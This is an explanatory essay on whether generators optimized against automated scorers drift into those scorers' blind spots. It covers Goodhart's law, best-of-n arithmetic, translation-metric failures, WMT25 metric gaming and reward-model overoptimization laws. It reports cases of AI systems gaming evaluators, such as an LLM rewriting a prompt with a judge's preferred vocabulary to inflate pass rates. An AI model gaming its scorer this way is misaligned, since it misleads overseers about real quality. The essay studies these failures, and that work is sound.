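# Do content generators drift toward the blind spots of the automated scorers that check them?

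## Generators, scorers and blind spots

Software now writes more product descriptions, advertisements, answers and web pages than people could read, so operators leave much of the checking to other software. It rates each piece, and the ratings determine what is published, which version of the generator is kept, or how the next round of training changes the generator.

For example, an online shop might use a language model to write a description of every item in its catalogue. A second language model marks each description from 1 to 10 against the shop's written standards for accuracy and usefulness. The shop publishes descriptions that score 8 or more and sends the rest back for another attempt.

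The writing model is the generator (the policy, in reinforcement learning papers). The marking model is the scorer. Scorers include any automated system whose ratings are used to train generators or to select, rank or block content, such as spam filters and search-ranking algorithms. The shop's scorer is a language-model judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade. Another common type is the reward model. Developers train it on records of which responses people preferred, and it gives each new response a single number.

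Amazon has tried something close to this on search advertisements. Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, describe a language model that writes headlines and another that marks their relevance from 0 to 5; the system discards and replaces any headline under 4. Human reviewers went through 150,000 of the ads and turned down only 2.79%. A fuller version of the judge agreed with them on 89.57% of ads, which sounds good until one notices that a judge accepting every single ad would have agreed on 97.21%. The more telling number is the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that the scorer accepts. Ads that the reviewers rejected and the judge accepted made up 1.53% of the total, so by simple division more than half of the bad ads got through. (The reviewers slipped too. A spot check found 29% of their rejections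 mistaken, so the true rate could be a fair way off.)

### Quality plus error

Write s for the score, q for the quality of a description by the standard the shop means to apply, and e for the scorer's error. Then

s = q + e.

A description can score 8 because it deserves an 8, or because it deserves a 4 and the judge's error is +4. The shop publishes both. A blind spot is a region of possible content where the error e is large and positive, so that bad content scores well. Suppose the judge overrates confident specifics and gives a 9 to a description of a kettle "tested for ten years of daily use", though nobody tested it. Invented test results are then one of this judge's blind spots.

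Nobody observes q directly, so a reference measure stands in for it. This is an independent check, such as human ratings, exact answers or a stronger judge, that is not used to optimize the generator.

Blind spots are hard to get rid of because a scorer reduces many considerations to one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a survey built around this idea. It defines the "proxy gap" as true value minus score, which is e with the sign reversed, and traces it through three kinds of scorer. Reward models trained on human preferences learn to reward whatever tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone. AI judges pass on their own biases. Programs that check only the final answer give a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same reward.

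Still, many errors do no harm. If the judge gave every description one point too many, the ranking would stay the same and the shop could raise its bar to 9. Negative errors waste good text (ads that the reviewers accepted and Amazon's judge rejected made up 8.90% of the total), but they don't draw a generator towards bad text. An error about descriptions that the generator never writes has no effect unless it starts writing them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors in a training reward as harmful, benign or beneficial, according to how they affect the increase in true reward during training.

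That arrangement would end if the generator drifted, meaning that a growing share of its output fell in the scorer's blind spots as optimization against that scorer continued.

### How pressure reaches the generator

Training on the score is the most direct way a generator could drift toward a scorer's blind spots. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the generator produces a response, the scorer gives it a score, and an update to the generator's parameters makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats over many batches.

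Preference training, of which direct preference optimization is the best-known method, does not use a live scorer. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same request, one marked "chosen" and one "rejected", and adjust the generator to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. An automated scorer usually still influences the result, because a strong language model picked the chosen responses in most of the popular datasets. Lambert notes that training often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one more, and some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to behaviour that neither response contained.

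Both methods normally include a brake. The training objective is the average score minus a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's output distribution has moved from its starting one. To estimate it, sample outputs from the trained generator, take the logarithm of the probability that the trained generator gives each one, subtract the logarithm of the probability that the original gave it, and average:

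KL = average of [log p_trained(output) − log p_original(output)].

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero for two identical generators. If every description the trained generator writes is half as probable under the original, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A larger β keeps the trained generator closer to the original but does not specifically steer it away from blind spots. If one extra confident sentence is enough to exploit a blind spot, the generator may be able to do so while staying very close to the original.

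The second route is selection. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production gate for content quality that automatically passes items whose low-quality score is below a threshold, while auditors sample the items that pass. Neither this kind of gate nor the shop's changes the generator. If 1% of drafts fall in a blind spot and always pass, while half of all other drafts pass, then about 2% of what the shop publishes is blind-spot material, and that share stays the same for years.

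Blind-spot material compounds if the shop uses published descriptions as examples or training data for the next version of the generator. If each version reproduces the mix it learned from, the odds of blind-spot material double every round, and after seven rounds it makes up more than half of the output. Real generators copy less faithfully, but the example shows how the effect compounds. The same thing happens with prompts, agents and models, since teams keep the ones that score best, as Gozel points out in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026). Keeping only the top-scoring draft out of several, known as best-of-n, favors blind-spot material more strongly than accepting every draft above a fixed score.

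Finally, drift can come from people who edit content until it passes. A merchant whose description got a 6 rewords it, resubmits it, gets a 7 and tries again. Software can also do the rewording. *E-GEO* (2025), a testbed for online shopping, includes a prompt for changing style, grammar and keywords, but not facts, so that a language model ranks a product higher. The text moves towards whatever scores well, even though no model's parameters change.

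### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. In their simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, and there is a threshold for acceptance. This is the same as the shop's rule, written with different symbols.

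That noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Descriptions reach 8 partly because they are good and partly because of chance errors in their favor, so the published ones are on average slightly worse than their scores indicate. This happens with any inexact metric, but the effect is usually mild. Its size depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, it finds that score and quality are negatively correlated among the very top scores.

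In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs beyond the range where anyone tested the scorer. The shop tested its judge on descriptions of about a hundred words, where more detail meant a better description. Training pushes the generator to six hundred words, where the extra detail is padding. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply.

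Causal Goodhart occurs when a scorer rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful writers who have the product in front of them tend to give exact measurements, so the judge rewards measurements. The generator then adds measurements to every description, even those for gift cards, without making the descriptions better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers of the same quality.

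Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. For example, a supplier could learn how the judge scores descriptions, then word its product data so that a shoddy kettle gets a glowing description. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Similarly, if the shop paid copywriters for each description that passed, they would have an incentive to produce descriptions just to collect the payment.

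In theory, regressional and extremal effects require only selection among existing drafts, while causal effects require someone to act on the text or its causes. Measurements rarely separate these effects cleanly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that causal effects would look much like regressional ones in its experiments.

### Telling drift from its lookalikes

A rising score usually reflects real improvement. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) tuned prompts with a Llama judge, then tested whether the gains held under other judges. It took ten prompts from its own method and ten from a rival method, and had judges from other model families rescore the same outputs. Its own prompts stayed ahead under every judge. This is what we would expect if the improvement were real, but it isn't conclusive, because judges from different families can share errors.

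A scorer can also be bad from the first day. Amazon's judge let through more than half of the bad ads in a single pass of grading, but that false-positive rate doesn't show whether the share of bad ads is growing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy reward to correlate with true reward on the starting generator's outputs, and defines reward hacking as ending up below that generator on true reward. The second condition is stricter than drift requires. The first helps separate drift from a scorer that was always bad, though it makes some results harder to interpret. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's training reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls while its true reward stayed near zero. But the training reward targeted surface features of the text, and its correlation with true reward was also near zero. Perhaps that scorer never tracked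 correctness well enough for the result to count as drift.

Deliberate attacks, such as text planted to make a judge return a high mark, exploit the same weaknesses but can succeed on the first attempt, even when nobody is optimizing the generator.

The test for drift requires that the score rise as optimization continues, that a reference measure not rise, and that a control run with the same generator and tasks but without that scorer show no such divergence. The reference must be a different measure, not just a new batch of products, because a drifting generator also does well on new products if the same scorer evaluates them. Lambert contrasts this with overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same metric. The control run accounts for unrelated changes in catalogues, prompts and human raters. The test is conservative and can miss early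 drift, because real improvements may still be raising the reference measure.

Gozel ran nearly the full test. A model wrote eight solutions to a small programming task, an evaluator scored them using visible tests and a judge's mark, and the best two seeded the next eight, for twelve rounds. Hidden tests served as the reference. On one task, 90 of 96 solutions in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. When the judge first solved the task itself, the same search ended with fully correct code, so the original judge was why the bug persisted. On two easier tasks, the generator wrote correct code from the start, and no gap appeared between the scores and the hidden test results. On the task with the bug, the gap appeared in the first round, so it is a better example of a scorer that had a blind spot from the start than of a generator drifting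 into one.

The drift is easier to see in an older experiment. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, using feedback and marks from a second copy of GPT-3.5. This judge's marks rose well above the human graders' marks, which fell in the last round. A third copy, which saw each essay on its own and took no part in the editing, gave marks close to the human ones. When the editor and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks shrank and was no longer statistically significant. So the gap depended on the conversation the judge had seen as well as on the essay. With GPT-4, the inflation was weaker and the human marks turned upwards in the later rounds.

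None of this requires a generator that intends to cheat. The update or selection rule uses only s, not q and e separately, so a point gained through error counts as much as one gained through quality. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads the earlier literature the same way, attributing the gap to the proxy rather than to the optimizer's intent. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a production case in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's prompt to raise a judge's pass rate. The rewritten prompt wrapped every explanation in stock phrases full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not improve. These figures come from single runs on small test suites. The optimizer had access to the judge's verdicts on failed cases, but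 no one had told it to target the judge's preferred keywords.

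## Choosing the output with the highest score

The online shop can change what customers read without changing its writing model. Suppose the model writes 100 descriptions of each kettle and the shop publishes the one the judge marks highest. This is best-of-n with n = 100. The published descriptions then differ systematically from the drafts, in ways that depend only on the judge's marks.

### How far selection moves the output

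Line up every draft that the generator could write in order of score, and let u be the share of drafts that score no higher than a given one. The median draft has u = 0.5 and the best has u = 1. A draft wins only if the other n − 1 drafts all score below it, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and it could be any of the n. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the draft's probability by n·u^(n−1). With n = 100, a median draft all but vanishes from the output, while one at the very top becomes 100 times as likely. The logarithm of this factor, averaged over the winners, is the KL divergence from the original generator:

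KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The shift is about 1.40 nats for 10 drafts, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000, so it grows much more slowly than the number of drafts.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many drafts it produces, selection can at best return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts, where a generator hardly ever writes the same draft twice, the formula is close to exact. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the winner outscores a fresh draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99% for n = 100.

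Neither figure depends on how good the scorer is. A scorer that gave every possible text a fixed but arbitrary score would produce the same 3.62-nat shift in the output and the same 99% win rate.

### What the winner's score is made of

We can use s = q + e to estimate how much quality the shop gains from its 3.62 nats. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.77. A perfect scorer would have selected a draft with an average quality of 2.51.

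| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's expected score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

This is an example of regressional Goodhart. Selection has pulled the output towards the scorer's errors without any training, and the overrating grows as fast as the quality does. The shop is still much better off than if it had published a random draft, because only one winner in 101 is worse than average, compared with half of all drafts. By the same symmetry, only one winner in 101 is underrated.

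The winner's score splits between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If quality had variance 1 and error had variance 4, the winner would score 5.61, and only a fifth of that, 1.12, would be quality. Error also accounts for more of the winner's lead over the average draft when a generator improves until all its drafts are decent, because the drafts then differ less in quality while the judge stays as noisy as before.

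### Light tails and heavy tails

The comforting part of this example depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The error distribution is light-tailed if this happens at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if it happens more slowly.

A draft can score 10 by combining a quality of 5 with an error of 5, or an ordinary quality with an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, the first combination is more than ten billion times more likely, because an error of 10 is extremely rare. If errors instead follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, errors above 10 occur about once in 200 drafts, while a quality above 5 still occurs about once in 3.5 million. Almost every draft that scores 10 is then an ordinary draft with a huge error.

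*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves formal versions of this intuition. It models selection as keeping every draft that scores above a threshold and then raising the threshold, which resembles best-of-n with ever larger n. When error and quality are independent, the result depends on their tails. If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and quality has a finite mean and a sufficiently thinner tail, the average quality of accepted drafts falls back toward the average of all drafts as the threshold rises, so any gains made at moderate thresholds disappear. If instead the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted drafts grows without bound.

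Heavy tails also make KL divergence an unreliable measure of safety. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, an altered generator can reach any average score, however high, while its KL divergence from the original stays arbitrarily small. It only has to produce a few extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more often.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scorers have such tails by running two open reward models on 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous case with random strings. A search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards on wildly improbable text. Using the best such string in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by a few hundredths of a point. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered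 a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence that the scorer's error is light-tailed.

The independence assumption causes more trouble, and Kwa and colleagues themselves think it fails in practice. They give an example where every error is light-tailed and errors average zero at each level of quality, yet selection still achieves nothing in the limit. In their example, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs but erratic for middling ones, so extreme scores come almost entirely from the middling ones.

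A blind spot also violates independence, and even a small one can make selection harmful. Suppose the shop's judge is perfect except that 1% of drafts invent test results, and these drafts always get the top score although their quality is −2. The chance that at least one draft contains invented results is about 10% among ten drafts and 63% among 100. The expected quality of the published description is about 1.20 with ten drafts and −0.35 with 100, so the shop would do better to publish a random draft than the top-scoring one of 100.

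Experiments show the same rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, first improved and then declined as the number of candidates grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by that turning point, after which stronger selection lowers true reward while the score and the KL divergence keep rising. Reward hacking can also appear outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot-control models that choose among candidate actions and found that larger n increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

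### Translation metrics as selectors

The most careful measurements come from machine translation, because the field has many automatic metrics and has long paid professionals to check them. The usual selection method is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system samples, say, 100 translations of a sentence, uses a metric to score each against all the others as if the others were correct, and keeps the one with the best average score. A simpler variant, best-of-n, scores each translation with a metric that needs no reference translation and keeps the one with the best score.

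COMET is a neural metric trained to predict human ratings of translations. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used it to choose among 100 sampled translations of each sentence, working between German and English. In one case, a musician leaves a band in 1970 in the German sentence but in 1980 in the chosen translation. COMET often selected a wrong number even when most of the samples had the right one.

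Choosing translations with BLEU and chrF++, older metrics that measure surface overlap, left 4.4% and 4.6% of numbers genuinely wrong. The figure was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on more detailed expert annotations. Accuracy on people's names also fell. Ordinary beam search, which looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model, got more numbers right than choosing with any of the metrics.

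The cause was COMET itself. Amrhein and Sennrich took correct translations and corrupted them one word at a time. Corrupting a number lowered the COMET score by 0.037 on average, while corrupting an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. The gap remained when they compared against good human translations, so the crude samples didn't cause it. Retraining COMET on about 61,000 deliberately corrupted examples recovered part of the lost accuracy on numbers and names, but beam search was still more accurate. The study covers one metric, one language pair and a fairly small translation model, so its exact percentages are not a reliable guide to other setups.

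A translation with a wrong year could still be better overall. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this directly in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 candidate translations per passage and used various metrics to choose among them. The reference measure was professional-style error annotation of 400 passages in each of six language pairs. The control was greedy decoding, where the same model writes the most probable next word each time.

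Choosing translations with a single neural metric raised that metric's score substantially and usually raised the scores of other neural metrics too. Human raters saw no general improvement over greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, they rated the selected translations significantly worse, even though other neural metrics scored them higher. The selected translations tended to be less accurate. For example, in a Chinese passage about an online order, the seller says the parcel hasn't shipped yet, but two metrics gave higher scores to a fluent English sentence saying the item is out of stock.

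Earlier studies had found that people preferred metric-selected translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency, which recent models already have without selection. That would fit the arithmetic above, where error makes up a larger share of the winner's score when drafts are more uniform, but the study didn't test this explanation and had only one rater per translation. More encouragingly, choosing by average rank across several metrics clearly beat greedy decoding in the human ratings; metrics that make different mistakes seldom all overrate the same candidate.

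Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, found that when one metric picks the output, scores from correlated metrics are inflated too, so checking the result with a closely correlated metric is nearly as misleading as checking it with the selector. They saw the same distortion against human scores. The distortion was uneven, though. When they compared translations selected by COMET with greedy ones, COMET and a surface metric agreed on the direction of change for about 63% of passages and disagreed on roughly a third.

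Pombal and colleagues also used the same metrics to select training data. They trained small translation models on 80,000 sentence pairs out of 10 million, chosen either at random or by a metric. Each metric favoured the model trained on the pairs it had selected, but filtering with one of them, CometKiwi, improved every score they measured, including the surface metrics that usually fall when a neural metric picks the final output. Using a metric only to select training data seems to leave much less room for exploiting a particular error, because the model still writes its own translations.

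The problem affects public rankings at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, where dozens of systems compete. The organizers publish a preliminary automatic ranking before the human ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, stated that human evaluation was superior and would replace the automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, wrote that some entrants had optimized their systems for the metrics used in the ranking, either in training or when selecting outputs. The organizers had added language-model judges partly to counter this, but some teams had used one of those judges as a training reward.

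The final results confirmed the warning. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system named Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but that human raters placed it considerably below the top systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the human raters. For English to Czech, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while the GPT-4.1 judge scored Gemini higher and the other judge scored the two almost equally.

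Shy-hunyuan-MT has only 7 billion parameters and was the best of the small open systems, so it would be wrong to call it a fraud. Its training included preference tuning, but that alone doesn't prove that one of the ranking metrics supplied the preferences. The automatic ranking still matters, because it decided which systems got a human evaluation and is the official result for the rest.

### Picking less greedily

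Combining metrics attacks the error itself. Other rules keep a single scorer and put less trust in its highest marks.

Soft best-of-n picks the published output from the candidates with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is a candidate's score. When λ is zero, every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. An operator who knows roughly where quality starts to fall can keep λ below that point, but finding it requires some reference measure. The robot study, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested four settings with 75 candidates on 60 cases. No setting was best for both task success and safety under every kind of scoring error, and the benefit was modest.

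A second approach is pessimism, an idea from reinforcement learning that treats an uncertain estimate as a low one. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies a pessimistic rule when selecting an output. On the arithmetic problems, the rule's accuracy kept improving with n after that of ordinary best-of-n had begun to fall. Such a rule should help the shop most when overrated drafts look unusual, but invented test results written in the house style might not look unusual.

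Earlier theory found best-of-n statistically suboptimal when measured by expected true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure how often its output wins a pairwise comparison, which is closer to how developers train and test reward models. Ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by this standard, but they give a simple variant that provably eliminates it while keeping optimal statistical performance. The guarantee applies to their mathematical setting, and whether it holds against a scorer with an unsuspected blind spot has to be tested empirically.

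### When the winners become training data

In the cases so far, each round of selection starts from the same generator. The translation filtering experiment did retrain a model, but on an outside pool of text. The shop's compounding problem returns once a generator is trained on its own selected output.

A simple model shows where this leads. In each round the operator draws from a very large pool of the generator's outputs, keeping each with probability proportional to e^s, and trains the next generator to reproduce the kept mixture exactly. If p₀(x) is the probability of output x at the start, then after t rounds

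p_t(x) is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(t·s(x)).

Each round of retraining has the same effect as raising λ in soft best-of-n by one, and repeated rounds eventually leave only the highest-scoring outputs. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) showed more generally in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that a generator retrained on curated samples ends up maximizing the curator's reward, even though the training objective doesn't include that reward.

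Even a small scoring error can determine what a generator ends up producing. If honest descriptions all score 8.9 and descriptions with invented tests all score 9.0, the odds of an invented test grow by a factor of about 1.105 each round. Descriptions with invented tests would go from 1% of the output to half after 46 rounds, and to nearly all of it after 100.

The conclusion holds only if the curator's preferences stay fixed, the score has a maximum, and the first generator can produce outputs at or near that maximum. The last condition is necessary because reweighting can't create a text that had zero probability. The simple model also assumes perfect copying, but real training introduces errors and may lead to texts that the first generator would never have written.

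The loss of diversity follows from the same formula. The average score climbs at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, so it stops climbing only when everything the generator writes scores the same. If a single description has the top score, the generator eventually writes only that description. This happens even with a perfect scorer, which has no blind spots.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the process in images. Its generator was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, then repeatedly retrained on curated samples. The curators' reward favoured airplanes, and their share of the output grew over the rounds. This growth matched the reward, so it counts as drift only if someone thinks the preference for airplanes is mistaken.

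Mixing real data into every round of training can limit collapse. If a fifth of each training set is real descriptions and the generator copies its training set perfectly, at least a fifth of its output keeps the real mixture, so full collapse can't occur. The protection depends on how much real data is added. When the image experiment included malicious curators who chose samples to mislead the generator, adding real images moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount failed to defend against the attack.

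Preferences may also change, since people's tastes respond to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users and the generator as changing each other, which alters where the process settles and adds the risk that preferences drift while diversity collapses. The paper proposes an algorithm that steers the eventual equilibrium by choosing which real reference examples to mix in and how heavily to weight them. It tests the algorithm on small image generators and on GPT-2 writing news text.

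## Training against a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning updates a generator after every batch, whereas retraining on selected outputs updates it once per round. The scores in reinforcement learning often come from a reward model. Suppose the shop replaces its judge with a reward model trained on its staff's choices between pairs of descriptions.

### The training loop

Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples so that it can do the task at all. They later measure KL divergence from this model, the starting generator.

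The starting generator then writes two descriptions of each product, and staff mark the better one. The reward model is typically another language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Its training turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that staff prefer A is 73%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

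The last stage is reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this, limits how much each update can change the generator, but the small changes add up. Unless developers retrain the reward model between rounds, it ends up scoring text from a generator quite unlike the one whose descriptions the staff compared.

Best-of-n always samples from the starting generator, but in reinforcement learning each update builds on the last one. Without a penalty, the KL divergence from the starting generator grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

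### An artificial gold standard

Finding the point at which real quality starts to fall would take a great many human comparisons at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They called it the gold model and defined its score as true quality.

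The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, always preferring the response it scored higher. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on all or part of the rest. They then optimized a generator against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in some. In this design, the proxy is the scorer and the gold model is the reference measure, which costs almost nothing to consult.

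They rescaled the gold scores so that the starting generator averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1. As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

### Two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the average gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

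In both formulas, α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new scores well. They chose the reinforcement learning law because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

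To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative α − 2βd to zero. This gives d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

and the gold score there is β times that distance.

With invented but plausible constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 drafts. By the formula, the whole gain is gone at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion drafts, so in practice best-of-n needs too much compute to reach the worst of the decline.

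For reinforcement learning with α = 0.7 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.51 when d = exp(1.8), or about 6.05, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 37 nats. The gain disappears at about 270 nats. Here an operator can pass the peak just by leaving the training running.

The exponential makes the second peak very sensitive to β. Cutting β by a fifth, to 0.2, doubles the distance to the peak and quadruples the KL divergence there, to about 148 nats. The same cut increases the distance to the best-of-n peak by only a quarter. An operator who estimates β from early training could therefore badly misjudge the best stopping point.

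### Why the gold score turns down

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because average quality would still rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the early shortfall, reflected in α, to the regressional effect of such errors. They attribute the later fall, governed by β, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the generator produces kinds of output that the proxy's training data didn't cover.

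*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with probability 0.49. One of these has quality 0.9 and reward 0.62, and the other has quality 0.6 and reward 0.48. The third output has probability 0.02, the lowest quality, 0.4, and the highest reward, 0.64. The reward looks reliable on ordinary output because it ranks the two common outputs correctly.

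Suppose we multiply each probability by e^(λ × reward) and rescale, as in soft best-of-n. As λ increases, the same rule and the same reward first raise average quality and then lower it. Average quality climbs from 0.74 to about 0.86 as the better common output displaces the worse one. After that, the only reward left to gain is the difference between 0.62 and 0.64, and average quality falls towards 0.4.

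### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. Gao and colleagues kept the generator at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and found that the formula's constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Under the formula above, the peak moves outwards quickly as β falls.

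More data helped too, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that, extra comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times had no effect on it.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger generator did not exploit the proxy noticeably faster. The generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiments compared only two sizes, so they are weak evidence about much larger generators.

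Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than the other method, both to improve and to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that suits one method therefore can't be assumed to suit the other.

At a given divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no better gold scores. The penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping it by hand would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, and notes that most implementations still use one in 2026. Even if the penalty only acts as an automatic stop, it helps an operator who can't measure true quality during the run.

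### What the gold curve leaves out

The gold standard is also a model, and it makes errors. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten drafts, and the gold model scored it 0.48. From 100 drafts, the proxy picked a passage about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55. Scores on single questions are noisy, but the gold model was wrong to rate the pothole answer above "A sponge", the riddle's usual answer.

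The proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so they could inherit its mistakes. A generator that exploits a shared mistake raises both the proxy and gold scores, which appears as improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work.

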